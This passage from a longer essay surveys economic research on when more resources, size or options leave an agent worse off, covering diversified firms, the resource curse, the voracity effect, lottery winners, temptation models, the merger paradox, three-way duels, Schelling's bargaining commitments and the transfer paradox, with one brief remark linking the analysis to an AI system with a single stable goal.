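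A fleet might also have added limousines because its owner saw the taxi business getting worse. To deal with this, Rawley looked at how far a few companies dominated each local limousine market in 1992. Taxi fleets were less likely to enter a dominated market, but there was no obvious reason for this to affect how productive one taxi fleet was compared with another in the same county. Using only the differences in expansion that market dominance predicted, Rawley estimated that productivity fell by 41%.

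Rawley then compared established fleets with start-ups. Start-ups were about 21% less productive than established fleets among firms that ran only taxis, but did equally well among firms that ran both taxis and limousines. An established fleet that adds limousines has to retrain its dispatchers and renegotiate with drivers and customers who are used to the old arrangements, whereas a start-up can plan for both businesses from the beginning. After adjusting for other differences between firms and markets, Rawley attributed a 16% fall in paid miles per cab to this rigidity. Rigidity was only part of the problem, since start-ups with limousines also had much less productive cabs than start-ups without them.

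The study shows that the taxi side of the business did much worse after firms added limousines, but not that the owners were worse off. Limousines also brought in money, and a fleet with both could share an office and a dispatching system. When Rawley combined the two businesses, diversified firms still looked much less productive, though this measure is rougher because limousine fares were not regulated in the same way. Rawley also did not count all the benefits of expanding, and expected the loss to shrink if fleets sold the cabs they couldn't keep busy. The study is about adding a second kind of business, and a taxi firm that only bought more taxis might have had less trouble.

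### What investors pay for diversified companies

Stock prices can be used to weigh costs and benefits together, since investors care about the profits of the whole company. Lang and Stulz (1994), in *Tobin's q, Corporate Diversification, and Firm Performance*, compared companies by Tobin's q, the ratio of a company's market value to the cost of replacing its assets. Throughout the 1980s, diversified companies had a lower q than comparable sets of specialized ones. Villalonga, in the 2003 overview *Research Roundtable Discussion*, puts the gap at 0.27 to 0.54, when a specialized company had a q of about 1.5. In 1995 Philip Berger and Eli Ofek estimated what each division of a diversified company would be worth if investors valued it like a typical specialized company in the same industry. The diversified companies were worth 13% to 15% less than the sum of these estimates. For the companies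 in their sample, a 15% discount came to about $250 billion.

Villalonga points out that people use the word "discount" for three different claims. A diversified company may be worth less than its specialized competitors, less than it would be if it were broken up, or less than if it had never diversified. Berger and Ofek measured the first, but only the other two compare a company with a different version of itself.

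The difference between the first claim and the third matters because companies don't diversify at random. Lang and Stulz also found that firms that diversified were already performing worse than firms that didn't. If a struggling company trades 12% below its competitors, buys a business in another industry and still trades 12% below them, it adds to the average discount for diversified firms even though the purchase didn't change its own discount.

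Several researchers tried to correct for this and for problems of measurement. José Manuel Campa and Simi Kedia adjusted for the differences between companies that diversify and companies that don't. John Graham, Michael Lemmon and Jack Wolf took account of the fact that the businesses diversifying companies bought were often cheap already. Sattar Mansi and David Reeb argued that the usual measure undervalues diversified companies because it counts debt at its book value. Villalonga's overview collects their estimates of how diversified companies compare with specialized ones:

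| Study | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Campa and Kedia | 9% to 13% lower | From no difference to 30% higher |
| Graham, Lemmon and Wolf | 9.6% to 13.7% lower | 5.7% to 6.6% lower |
| Mansi and Reeb | 4.5% lower | No difference |

Villalonga (2004), in *Does Diversification Cause the "Diversification Discount"?*, matched companies that diversified with similar ones that did not, and found that diversification does not reduce a company's value on average.

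The discount also depends on how researchers count a company's businesses. Most counted the divisions listed in companies' financial reports, but companies had to list a division only if it made up at least 10% of their sales, assets or profits. Villalonga (2004), in *Diversification Discount or Premium?*, used census data on individual workplaces instead. The average company in her sample reported 1.7 divisions but had businesses in 7.9 industries, and one had businesses in 133. The same companies showed a discount in the financial report data and a premium in the census data. Villalonga suggests that investors may mark down companies whose businesses are unrelated and pay extra for those whose businesses are related.

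Hund, Monk and Tice (2024), in *The Berger–Ofek Diversification Discount Is Just Poor Firm Matching*, attribute the discount to Berger and Ofek's method, which compares diversified companies, usually large and old, with specialized companies that are on average 15 times smaller. Investors pay less per dollar of sales for large companies, whether diversified or specialized, probably because small, young ones have more room to grow. A typical company with sales of $400 million is worth $1.60 per dollar of sales, and one with $200 million is worth $1.78. A diversified company made up of two $200 million divisions would therefore appear to trade at a discount of about 10%, even if investors were indifferent to diversification. When Hund and colleagues applied the method to large specialized companies, they found nearly the same discount.

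These critics don't all agree. Hund and colleagues repeated one of Villalonga's matching tests on a larger sample, and the discount barely changed, so they doubt that it arises because weak firms choose to diversify. Lamont and Polk (2002), in *Does diversification destroy value?*, defend the original finding. They found that a company's value fell when events in its industries, rather than its own choices, made investment more uneven across its divisions. But Villalonga notes that this kind of unevenness has almost no correlation with how diversified a company is. Divisions with very different needs may be hard to run together, whether a company has two or ten.

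### Survivors, rising costs and slow growth

Companies that fail drop out of the records, which can distort a comparison in either direction. *Survival and value* (2023) argues that this makes conglomerates, companies with businesses in several industries, look worse than they are, because their divisions can support each other through bad years. If half of 100 separate businesses end up worth $120 million each and the other half go bankrupt and are worth nothing, the average is $60 million, but a researcher who looks only at the survivors will find $120 million. If each strong business is instead paired with a weak one, and the strong one's cash keeps the weak one going until it is worth $40 million, the average rises to $80 million. Yet the paired businesses will appear to be worth a third less than the independent ones.

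Survivorship bias probably made old companies look better in Canbäck's sample. A company has to be reasonably profitable to reach old age, while the young companies include some that are about to fail. Before Canbäck allowed for this, executives' isolation seemed to increase profits.

A company can also gain by growing even when its average cost rises. A factory that makes 1,000 lamps at $10 each and sells them at $15 earns $5,000. If it can make another 200 only by paying overtime, at $13 each, its average cost rises to $10.50 but its profit rises to $5,400. It should stop when the next lamp costs more than $15 to make, whatever its average cost. Canbäck places the largest manufacturers in his sample at about the size where average costs begin to rise, but this doesn't mean that they would gain by shrinking.

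Slow growth also doesn't necessarily mean that a large company is doing worse. A company with sales of $10 billion that grows by 4% adds $400 million, while one with sales of $1 billion that grows by 10% adds $100 million. Large companies may slow down because they have already taken the best opportunities in their markets, or because they have reached their stopping point and have no reason to grow further.

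### Are the largest firms losing ground?

If size were a serious handicap, we would expect smaller competitors to take business from the largest firms. Canbäck reports that, measured by value added, large American manufacturers had kept pace with the growth of manufacturing since the 1960s. For a while they seemed to be losing business, because by Canbäck's figures their employment fell from 16 million in 1979 to 11 million in 1994, while total private employment rose from 99 million to 123 million. But employment is a poor measure of output, because a firm can replace workers with machines or buy in what they used to make.

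Over a longer period and across the whole economy, the largest firms have grown relative to the rest. The economists Spencer Kwon, Yueran Ma and Kaspar Zimmermann estimate that the top 1% of American corporations held about 70% of corporate assets in the early 1930s and about 97% in the 2010s. Some of the leading firms also span many lines of business. Research Affiliates' *Everything Everywhere All at Once* describes Alphabet, Amazon, Apple and Microsoft as conglomerates, and puts them at about a fifth of the value of the US market for large companies' shares. This suggests that coordination costs have not been high enough to prevent large firms from growing, though it doesn't prove that the firms are well run, since they may also gain from mergers or from customers who find it hard to leave.

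Information technology may have helped large firms, though it could have either helped or hurt them, as Coase expected of the telephone. In 1994 Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that American industries that invested more in computers tended to have smaller firms a few years later, which fits the idea that computers make it easier to buy from other companies. Kwon and colleagues found that the largest firms gained most in industries that invested heavily in research and information technology. Both can be true, because a firm can sell more while employing fewer people. Tania Babina and colleagues reported in 2024 that firms that hired more AI specialists during the 2010s grew faster, and that this growth was concentrated among firms already large. Those specialists mostly worked on systems that make predictions from data, so the finding may not apply to AI agents that can do an employee's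 job.

### When companies break themselves up

Together, the studies are good evidence that size and variety have disadvantages, but weak evidence that large firms in general would be better off smaller. Particular companies may still have grown past the point where they should have stopped. The most direct sign would be a company becoming more valuable by getting rid of something, and Villalonga's overview cites several studies in which share prices rose when companies announced plans to sell or spin off divisions.

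However, most studies of companies that bought businesses in new industries also found that share prices rose. Villalonga's explanation is that companies usually make such changes when they are doing badly, and investors welcome almost any change of course. Companies also tend to break themselves up when their managers expect to gain from it, so their results are weak evidence of what would happen to the rest. For those that did gain, keeping the division had probably done more harm than good until the managers were willing to let it go.

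## Windfalls in divided countries, firms and people

Managers sometimes keep a division that their shareholders would be better off selling. The proof that extra resources can't hurt excludes such cases by assuming a single decision-maker with stable goals. Few countries or companies fit that description, and many people don't either. Windfalls such as oil revenue, a court award or a lottery prize are a good test of whether extra resources can hurt in these cases, because they change little else.

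### The resource curse

*Natural Resource Abundance and Economic Growth* (Sachs and Warner, 1995) found that countries that exported a lot of farm products, minerals and fuels relative to their GDP tended to grow more slowly than others in the two decades after 1970. Economists call this the resource curse. In an update, Sachs and Warner (1997) estimated that a country with resource exports of 32% of GDP grew about 1.5 percentage points a year more slowly than one with the average of 16%. Their smallest estimate was 0.6 points. If the average country grew by 3% a year, it would be 81% richer after 20 years, while the resource-rich one would be 34% richer on the larger estimate or 60% on the smaller. The pattern held after they adjusted for investment, openness to trade, the rule of law and changes in export prices.

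Slower growth doesn't necessarily leave a country worse off. Suppose oil raises a country's income from 100 to 120 but cuts its growth from 3% a year to 2%. For almost 19 years, its income is higher than it would have been without the oil, and after that it is lower. A government that foresaw this and cared about the distant future could leave the oil in the ground, so a theory of the curse also has to explain why governments extract it anyway.

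One explanation is Dutch disease, named after the Netherlands, where a large gas field was discovered in 1959. People spend some of the resource money on things that must be produced locally, such as haircuts and buildings. Workers and capital move into those trades, and manufacturing shrinks. This is harmful only if factory jobs are worth more than they pay. They may be, because factories may teach skills that other firms later use, a benefit no single employer counts when deciding whether to close. Sachs and Warner call the evidence for such benefits "somewhat speculative", though they found that manufactured exports grew more slowly in resource-rich countries. Any such loss arises because firms decide separately, and a government could address it by paying factories for the training they provide.

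Another explanation is that resource prices swing widely. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke report in *Volatility and the Natural Resource Curse* (2008) that yearly growth had a standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points in countries where resource exports exceeded 19% of GDP, compared with 2.8 points where they were below 5%. Suppose a firm needs $80 a year to keep a research project going. If it earns a steady $100, the project survives. If it earns $160 one year and $40 the next, and cannot save or borrow, it abandons the project in the first bad year, even though its average income is the same. Van der Ploeg and Poelhekke estimate that resources directly raise growth but that the harm from volatility outweighs this benefit, especially in countries with poorly developed banks and financial markets.

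A government could protect its economy from these swings by saving in good years. Many have instead raised spending by more than the windfall, even when they had good reason to expect prices to fall soon.

### Several groups with one budget

In *Are Windfalls a Curse?* (1994), Tornell and Lane explain this with a game. The players are powerful groups within a country, such as ministries, provincial governments and state-owned companies, which can all draw on the same public funds. At every moment, each group decides how much to take from the funds and how much of its own money to spend. It can store the rest where the others can't reach it, for example in a wasteful building project that pays kickbacks into a secret bank account. Money stored this way earns less than it would have in the public funds.

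Suppose (the numbers are invented) that public funds earn 10% a year and private stores earn 4%. With two groups, each takes 6% of the public funds a year. Whatever one group leaves in the funds then grows by 10% minus the 6% that the other takes, or 4%. That is what it would earn in a private store, so neither group gains by changing how much it takes. In general, if there are n groups, public funds earn r and private stores earn β, each group takes a share of

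(r − β)/(n − 1).

Now suppose that higher export prices raise the return on public funds to 13%.

| Groups | Total taken before | Total taken after | Growth of public funds before | Growth of public funds after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12% | 18% | −2% | −5% |
| 3 | 9% | 13.5% | 1% | −0.5% |
| 4 | 8% | 12% | 2% | 1% |

The windfall adds three percentage points to the return, and two groups respond by taking six points more. Tornell and Lane call this the voracity effect. No group has made a mistake, because the others would take most of whatever it tried to save. A single decision-maker who knew the boom was temporary would save part of the windfall and be better off.

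In this version of the model, the windfall leaves every group as well off as before, because the gain from higher prices equals the loss from moving money into stores of wealth that earn less. The country wastes the whole windfall but ends up no worse off. The outcome is worse in *The Voracity Effect* (Lane and Tornell, 1999), where a windfall reduces growth.

Later work suggests that the effect is fragile. Strulik (2012), in *The voracity effect revisited*, shows that if people are fairly unwilling to shift consumption from one period to another, there is another equilibrium in which no group hoards and all are better off, and voracity then disappears. In Claeys and Maravalle's *Policy Rent Seeking, Growth and Inequality in a Model with Voracity*, the effect is weaker when groups have unequal bargaining power. An improvement in technology can trigger it, but a rise in export prices does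 not.

Tornell and Lane's evidence comes from a handful of countries. Coffee prices soared after a frost destroyed many coffee trees in 1975. Cameroon, where they judge that one authority controlled the budget, received a windfall of 9% of GDP and improved its balance with the rest of the world by 0.4% of GDP. Costa Rica and Côte d'Ivoire, where several groups shared control, received windfalls of 11% and 20%, and their balances worsened by 1.7% and 5.7%. Nigeria's exports rose from $12 billion in 1978 to $28 billion in 1980, then fell back to $13 billion by 1982. During the boom, two rival regions each got a steel mill. The mills were supposed to cost $1 billion each but cost $4 billion and $2 billion, and neither had run above a quarter of capacity.

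These cases fit the theory, but Tornell and Lane had to judge which governments were divided, relying on what other researchers had written about each country. They note that formal categories such as federation or dictatorship did not predict how a country would handle a windfall. Knowing that a government wasted its windfall makes it easy to conclude that the government was divided.

### Producing or grabbing

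In the voracity model, waste cancels the windfall, but *Institutions and the Resource Curse* (Mehlum, Moene and Torvik, 2006) describes how a resource can leave a country poorer than it would have been without it. The paper's model has a fixed number of entrepreneurs, who either run businesses or try to get resource money through lobbying, bribery or force. Businesses are one another's customers, so each is more profitable when there are more of them.

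Suppose a country has 100 entrepreneurs, who can each either run a business or grab oil money. A business earns $30,000 when all 100 produce, $26,000 when 80 do and $22,000 when 60 do. The country's institutions are so weak that the grabbers get all the oil money. Entrepreneurs switch from producing to grabbing until both pay the same.

| Oil revenue | Producers | Grabbers | Income of each | Total income |
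|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 0 | $30,000 | $3.0 million |
| $520,000 | 80 | 20 | $26,000 | $2.6 million |
| $880,000 | 60 | 40 | $22,000 | $2.2 million |

Each of the 100 entrepreneurs, including the grabbers, would be better off if the country had no oil. But a grabber who went back to running a business would earn no more, and the oil would still be there for the others to fight over. Free disposal fails because nobody can give up the oil on behalf of all the entrepreneurs.

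Better institutions can remove the problem. Let λ be the amount of oil money a producer receives for every dollar that goes to a grabber. Nobody grabs if λ is at least

R/(R + P),

where R is the oil revenue and P is the total profit when everyone produces. With $880,000 of oil revenue and $3 million in profits, this threshold is about 0.23. A country above it keeps all 100 businesses and has an income of $3.88 million, so the oil is a pure gain. With only $520,000 of oil revenue, the threshold is 0.15. A country with a λ of 0.2 would therefore keep all its businesses with the smaller amount of oil but lose about five of them to grabbing with the larger one. Its income would peak at $3.75 million, with $750,000 of oil revenue, and fall to about $3.6 million at $880,000, which is still more than it would have without oil.

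Mehlum and colleagues tested the idea on 87 countries between 1965 and 1990, using Sachs and Warner's data and an index of institutions that runs from 0 to 1. It combines ratings for the rule of law, the quality of the bureaucracy, corruption, and the risks that a government will seize property or break contracts. They estimated the effect of resource exports, as a share of national income, on yearly growth as

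−14.34 + 15.40 × institutional quality.

Among countries halfway up the index, those with resource exports ten percentage points higher tend to grow about 0.7 percentage points more slowly. The effect reaches zero at an index of 0.93. Only 15 of the 87 countries met that level, including Norway, Canada, Australia and the United States. Institutions mattered even more when Mehlum and colleagues counted only minerals, which are easier to loot than farmland. Adjusting for ethnic and linguistic divisions made little difference, so ethnic conflict probably doesn't fully explain the result.

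Sachs and Warner had played down the role of institutions because countries with more resources did not have much worse ones. Mehlum and colleagues reply that a windfall can do harm where institutions are already weak, even if it doesn't weaken them further. But institutions are hard to separate from whatever else makes a country succeed, and ratings of a country's institutions may partly reflect how well its economy was already doing.

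### Is there a curse on average?

Studies disagree widely on how natural resources affect economic growth. Havranek, Horvath and Zeynalov (2015), in *Natural Resources and Economic Growth*, collected 402 estimates from 33 studies. About 40% found that resources significantly reduced growth, 40% found no significant effect and 20% found that resources increased it. The average partial correlation between resources and growth, which holds other factors fixed, was only −0.07.

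Even this may be too negative if researchers and journals prefer results that confirm the curse. Imprecise studies produce widely varying results, so if journals publish mainly the negative ones, the published imprecise studies will be more negative on average than the precise ones. After correcting for this and for differences in method, Havranek and colleagues found weak overall support for a curse. The published version, *Natural Resources and Economic Growth* (2016), covers 605 estimates from 43 studies and reaches the same conclusion.

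Havranek and colleagues found that studies' results depend on whether researchers allow the effect to vary with institutions, whether they adjust for investment, and which resources they count. Oil seems less harmful than diamonds and precious metals. *The Paradox of Plenty* (Dauvin and Guerreiro, 2017), a larger survey of 1,419 estimates from 69 studies, found a mild resource curse, but only in developing countries. The curse disappeared where institutions were best, and may even have become a benefit.

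Much of the dispute is about what it means to be rich in resources. Economists call the amount of resources a country has abundance, and its reliance on them dependence. Suppose two countries each export $10 billion of copper a year. One has a GDP of $200 billion, so copper exports are 5% of its economy, and the other has a GDP of $25 billion, so they are 40%. Sachs and Warner's measure ranks the second country as much richer in resources, although it exports no more copper. If war or bad government had kept that country poor, its low GDP would raise its ranking, and researchers using the measure could mistakenly attribute its poverty to copper.

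Results differ greatly depending on whether studies measure resource dependence or abundance. In Dauvin and Guerreiro's 2016 working paper, 79% of the statistically significant estimates based on dependence were negative, while 72% of those based on abundance were positive. Brunnschweiler and Bulte (2008), in *The resource curse revisited and revised*, argue that the curse may not be real, because in their estimates dependence doesn't affect growth and abundance increases it. In a reply, van der Ploeg and Poelhekke (2010) argue that researchers who ignore volatility may wrongly conclude that resources have no effect. Their evidence suggests that resource exports help stable countries but make volatile ones more volatile, which indirectly harms growth. Viguié (2026), in *The Natural Resources Curse and Critical Raw Materials*, compared countries and found that the minerals needed in the energy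 transition had no robust effect on growth.

Results also depend on whether researchers look at growth or at income. Daw (2024), in *Natural resources and development*, studied 130 countries from 1990 to 2019 and found that higher resource revenue went with much higher income per person, mainly because of oil and very rich countries. Part of that income is the oil money itself, so the result doesn't show that the rest of the economy did well. Daw also describes research on American states by John Boyce and Herbert Emery, who found that states with more of their workforce in mining, forestry and fishing grew more slowly but had higher average incomes, so their slower growth didn't mean that resources had made them poorer.

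In 2015, Brock Smith came close to comparing countries with themselves. He studied major resource discoveries since 1950 and, among other methods, compared each country with a weighted mix of similar countries that had found nothing. Havranek and colleagues report that the discoveries were associated with high long-run growth. This makes it unlikely that resources usually leave countries worse off, but they could still do serious harm in countries where people can profit by grabbing them.

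### Managers with spare cash

Shareholders face a similar problem when managers control a windfall. In 1986 the economist Michael Jensen described the danger of what he called free cash flow, the money a company has left after paying for every project worth its cost. Shareholders would like this money back, but managers who would rather run a larger company are tempted to spend it on expansion. Jensen's main example was the oil industry after prices rose in the 1970s. Oil companies kept spending heavily on exploration that earned poor returns, and they bought businesses they knew little about. Mobil bought the owner of a department store chain, and Exxon bought a maker of office equipment.

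Suppose a company receives $60 million it has no good use for, and its managers spend it on a business worth $45 million. They have wasted $15 million, but the shareholders are still $45 million better off than without the windfall. The shareholders end up worse off only if the managers lose more than the windfall itself. For example, if the managers use the windfall to borrow another $60 million and spend all $120 million on a business worth $50 million, they lose $70 million, which leaves the shareholders $10 million poorer than if the money had never arrived.

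Jensen's remedy was debt. A company that has to make large interest payments has less cash for its managers to waste, and if it misses a payment, its lenders can take it to court. A promise to pay dividends is weaker because managers can break it. Debt is therefore a way to dispose of cash, though it can also bankrupt a company in a bad year.

In a 1994 paper, Olivier Blanchard, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer studied what managers did with windfalls at 11 American companies that had won or settled lawsuits. The awards added cash without making the companies' next projects any more promising, so managers acting for shareholders should have paid most of it out. The three economists report that managers generally kept the money or spent it in ways that helped keep the company independent and themselves in charge. Tornell and Lane compare this to groups squandering a national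 windfall. A study of 11 companies with poor prospects can't show how often this happens elsewhere, and a company with good projects but no money to pay for them would benefit from the same award.

### Lottery winners

Chance decides how much each lottery winner gets, so small winners show roughly what would have happened to big winners without their money. This comparison is much closer to comparing an agent with itself than any available for countries.

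In 2011 Scott Hankins, Mark Hoekstra and Paige Marta Skiba compared people who had won between $50,000 and $150,000 in a Florida lottery with people who had won less than $10,000. Over the first two years, the bigger winners were about half as likely to go bankrupt. Over the next three, they were more likely to, by enough to cancel out the earlier difference. The bigger winners who went bankrupt had about as much debt and as few assets as the small winners who did, although the prize would have covered what most of them owed.

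The money postponed bankruptcy but did not prevent it. Still, bigger winners were no more likely than smaller winners to go bankrupt over the five years, and they had presumably enjoyed spending the money. No known study supports the popular claim that 70% of lottery winners go bankrupt. The National Endowment for Financial Education, the American charity usually named as its source, disowned the claim in 2018.

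Swedish evidence is more encouraging. Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed lottery players 5 to 22 years after they had won, and reported in 2020 that large prizes increased life satisfaction. The gain lasted more than a decade and showed no sign of fading, although effects on day-to-day happiness and mental health were smaller. The two studies can both be right, because bankruptcy affects a small minority, who may handle money unusually badly, while the Swedish survey describes winners in general. Many large Swedish prizes were also worth more than those in the Florida study.

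### What temptation costs

Even someone who handles money well can be worse off with more choices if some of them are tempting. In 2001 the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer published a model of this in which every option x has two values. One, u(x), is how good the option is by the person's own considered judgment, and the other, v(x), is how tempting it is. A menu A is worth

max [u(x) + v(x)] − max v(y),

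where both maxima run over everything on the menu. The first term reflects a compromise between judgment and temptation, and it determines what the person chooses. The second subtracts the pull of the most tempting option, whether or not the person gives in to it.

Suppose a salad has u = 4 and v = 0, and a burger has u = 0 and v = 3. A menu with only the salad is worth (4 + 0) − 0, or 4. If the restaurant also offers the burger, the person still orders the salad, because its total of 4 is higher than the burger's 3. But the burger's pull of 3 is now subtracted, so the menu is worth 4 − 3, or 1. The person eats the same meal but is worse off because resisting the burger took effort.

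The loss depends on how tempting the burger is:

| Temptation of the burger | What the person orders | Value of the menu |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Salad | 4 |
| 1 | Salad | 3 |
| 3 | Salad | 1 |
| 5 | Burger | 0 |

If the temptation is 5, the person gives in, and the menu is worth 0, the same as a menu with only the burger. Making the burger even more tempting would not lower the menu's value further, because someone who gives in does not have to resist.

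A person who expects all this would give up as much as 3 units of value to eat somewhere that doesn't serve burgers. People do sometimes choose to limit their own options. Nava Ashraf, Dean Karlan and Wesley Yin offered customers of a Philippine bank an account that paid no extra interest and locked up their savings until they reached a date or an amount they had chosen. Of the customers offered the account, 28% opened one. The other 72% may not have been tempted to spend their savings, or may not have foreseen that they would be.

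A windfall usually adds good options as well as tempting ones. Suppose extra money lets someone go to a restaurant that serves the salad, the burger and a grilled fish with u = 7 and v = 1. The person orders the fish, and the menu is worth 8 − 3 = 5, more than the 4 from the salad alone. The temptation of the burger still lowers the menu's value, but the fish more than makes up for it. This could be why lottery winners do well on average even if some struggle with temptation.

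### An agent without internal conflict

If nothing tempts an agent, v is zero for every option and the value of a menu is the highest u on it. Extra options can't lower that value, and they can't lower it when the most tempting option is always also the best one. A single group in control of a country's budget has no rivals to keep money from, and an owner who runs the company alone has no manager to worry about. These agents can still lose from extra resources, but only for other reasons.

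Being mostly united may give little protection. In Tornell and Lane's model, a single authority saves part of a temporary windfall, but the growth of public funds falls most when there is one rival. It falls less with more rivals, because each group then raises the share it takes by less. Claeys and Maravalle find that when groups are unequal, the effect of adding another depends on how it changes the balance of power, so the number of groups may be a poor guide to the harm division does.

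A united agent can also misjudge how long a windfall will last. Sachs and Warner describe an argument that overly optimistic forecasts of commodity prices in the 1970s and 1980s led governments to build projects that made no sense once prices fell. A single authority that believed the forecasts could have made the same mistake, and might have made a bigger one because nobody could block its plans.

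Undivided control also doesn't make a windfall good for anyone else. Tornell and Lane's examples of governments that saved their windfalls include those of Suharto in Indonesia and Augusto Pinochet in Chile, both dictators who had opponents killed. An AI system with a single stable goal would avoid the losses described here as long as it stayed undivided, so it would have one less reason to turn down resources.

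## When others respond to an agent's strength

An agent with a single stable goal can still end up worse off by becoming stronger if other agents respond to its strength. This can happen even if the agent reasons perfectly and its resources need no upkeep. The proof that extra options can't hurt applies only if everyone else's behaviour stays fixed, but a seller, for example, may charge a rich buyer more than a poor one.

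### Two firms that earn less by merging

A merger seems to leave two firms with every option they had before, plus the option to coordinate. Salant, Switzer and Reynolds (1983), in *Losses From Horizontal Merger*, found that it can nevertheless reduce their combined profit. They used Cournot's model of 1838, in which each firm decides how much to produce and the price depends on the total. Suppose production costs nothing and the price is

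P = 1 − Q,

where Q is total output. If a firm's competitors produce X between them, the firm earns q(1 − X − q) by producing q. This is highest when

q = (1 − X)/2.

With three firms, all of them follow this rule when each produces 1/4. The price is then 1/4, and each firm earns 1/16. After two of them merge, the two remaining firms both follow the rule when each produces 1/3.

| | Three separate firms | After two merge |
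|---|---|---|
| Output of the merging pair | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Output of the outsider | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Price | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Joint profit of the pair | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| Profit of the outsider | 0.0625 | 0.111 |

The merged firm produces less than the two separate firms did in total, because it takes into account how each one's output lowers the price the other receives. The outsider responds by producing more, and its profit rises by 78%.

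If the outsider had kept producing 1/4, the merged firm would have produced 3/8 and earned 0.141, more than the pair earned before. The proof guarantees this gain when nobody else reacts, but the outsider's reaction turns it into a loss.

The merged firm might try to avoid the loss by announcing that its two divisions will keep producing 1/4 each. The outsider has no reason to believe this, because if it did and produced 1/4 itself, the merged firm would do better by cutting its output from 1/2 to 3/8. The outsider can work this out, so it produces more than 1/4 from the start. That makes the merged firm want to cut further, and the two settle at 1/3 each. The carmaker that bought its brake supplier had a similar problem, but in that case the division's own manager doubted the promise.

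Nobody in this example lacks time, information or intelligence. Being bounded would actually help the merged firm, because if it couldn't reconsider its output, and others knew this, it would earn the old 0.125.

The loss isn't confined to markets with three firms. If M firms out of N merge, they gain only if

(N + 1)² > M(N − M + 2)².

Dunaway's lecture slides, *Horizontal Merger Paradox* (2017), put the minimum for a profitable merger at 80% of the firms in the market. With ten firms, nine would have to merge. Lower costs can make a smaller merger profitable, but the saving may have to be substantial. By Dunaway's formula, if two firms out of three merge, they need to cut their unit costs by 3% if those costs are half the most any customer would pay, and by 9% if they are a quarter of it. Dunaway says that mergers typically save 1% to 2%.

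*Losses Due to Merger* (Cave, 1980) finds the same effect in settings quite different from Cournot's model, so that model alone doesn't explain it. Suppose three people must agree unanimously on how to divide $1, and equal bargaining power gives each of them a third. If two of them bargain as one, there are only two parties, and each party gets 50 cents. The two who merged then get 25 cents each, less than before, because they now have one veto between them instead of two.

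In another of Cave's games, which has three players, two of them earn $2 each when they act separately, because each is tempted to take advantage of the other. If they merge, they can cooperate, and would earn $6 in total if the third player kept making the same move. But the third player knows they will cooperate, and does better by switching to a move that leaves them with nothing.

Salant and colleagues assume the merger is imposed on the firms from outside. Firms that foresaw the loss would stay apart, so the prospect of a loss would limit how far they merge but not leave them worse off. The model also seems too pessimistic about real mergers. In a 2007 review of many studies, Budzinski and Kretschmer concluded that between a quarter and half of mergers are unprofitable, whereas in the model nearly all mergers between two firms are unprofitable if the market has more than two firms. Some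 of the real failures must also have other causes, such as the coordination costs of running a bigger company.

Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007) tested the prediction in laboratory markets with three or four firms in *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*. Total output was close to what the theory predicts, but merged firms produced significantly more than their competitors, so merging did not cost them money. The experimenters attribute this to aspiration levels, roughly the profit players feel they should make. Perhaps players running merged firms would not accept less than the two firms had earned before merging, and their competitors responded by producing less.

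### The best shot in a three-way duel

Strength can also make an agent a target. Amengual and Toral analyse a three-person duel in *Truels, or the survival of the weakest*. On each turn, a randomly selected person chooses a target and shoots, until only one person is left. Suppose Ann hits every time, Ben hits 80% of the time and Cal hits 50% of the time.

Ann, Ben and Cal each do best by aiming at the more dangerous of the other two, so Ben and Cal aim at Ann while Ann aims at Ben. Ann is the first to be hit 57% of the time. Otherwise Ben is hit first, and Ann then beats Cal two times out of three. Ann survives 29.0% of the time, Ben 34.8% and Cal, the worst shot, 36.2%.

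To see whether Ann's aim hurts her, we should compare her with a less accurate Ann and leave Ben and Cal as they are:

| Ann's hit rate | Whom Cal aims at first | Ann's chance of survival |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Ben | 31.6% |
| 79% | Ben | 37.8% |
| 81% | Ann | 23.7% |
| 100% | Ann | 29.0% |

From 60% upwards, better aim helps Ann until she overtakes Ben. Cal then starts aiming at her, and her chance of surviving falls by more than a third. Further practice helps again, but even perfect aim doesn't make up for what she lost. This is net harm in the strict sense, and it comes from being the strongest rather than from good aim itself.

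The result depends on the players' hit rates and on how many players there are. Amengual and Toral find that the best shot is the most likely winner over the largest range of hit rates, and that in a league where players of every ability meet in threes, the best shots win most often. The best shot's chances get worse in duels with more players, because everyone else aims at the best shot.

### Winning by giving up options

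Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that having more money, intelligence or military force than the other side is not always an advantage in a negotiation, and that such qualities "often have a contrary value." For instance, donors may give aid to a government that can't collect taxes but refuse it to one that can.

His main example is a buyer for whom a house is worth $20,000. The seller knows this and would accept less, but there is no obvious price for them to settle on. The buyer then makes a binding bet with someone else, in which he loses $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the house would cost him $22,000 in all, so he would walk away. A seller who can see the bet has to choose between $16,000 and no sale, so the buyer gains by giving up his ability to pay more.

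The trick fails if the seller doesn't know about the bet, or if the seller finds the third party and pays a modest sum to have the bet cancelled. The seller could also commit first, to $19,000. If the buyer and seller commit at the same time, there is no sale, although both would have gained from one.

Schelling thought negotiators used the tactic often, if not always deliberately. Union leaders who tell their members that the company can easily afford $2 an hour make it hard for themselves to accept $1.60, and the company knows it. An American president whose position is fixed by law when Congress won't meet for months can refuse concessions that a freer president would end up making. Schelling spent five years on foreign-aid and military negotiations before writing the essay, and recalls in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* that he continually saw his ideas at work there.

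The house buyer benefited from an option that most buyers lack, an enforceable bet that the seller could see, so having fewer options is not better in general. An agent that can bind itself in public can keep its money and still bargain like someone without it. Being able to pay hurts an agent when others can see that ability and the agent has no way to give it up.

### Gifts and forecasts

In international trade, a gift can harm the country that receives it. Suppose (the numbers are invented) that a country earns $100 million a year from coffee and gets a gift of $10 million. The donor, now poorer, buys less coffee, and the price falls. If coffee earnings drop by 15%, the country has $95 million including the gift, less than it had before. Economists call this the transfer paradox. *The Transfer Paradox* calls it the strong form when the donor also ends up better off. David Gale showed in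 1974 that this can happen even in a model with stable markets, provided there are at least three countries.

A country that aid would make worse off can refuse it. *Optimal Foreign Aid and Tariffs* assumes that aid is voluntary on both sides, so any aid we observe must benefit both countries. This is free disposal again, and it works better here than it did for the merged firm because everyone can see that a country has refused the money. But the government must still foresee how the aid would change prices, which is difficult.

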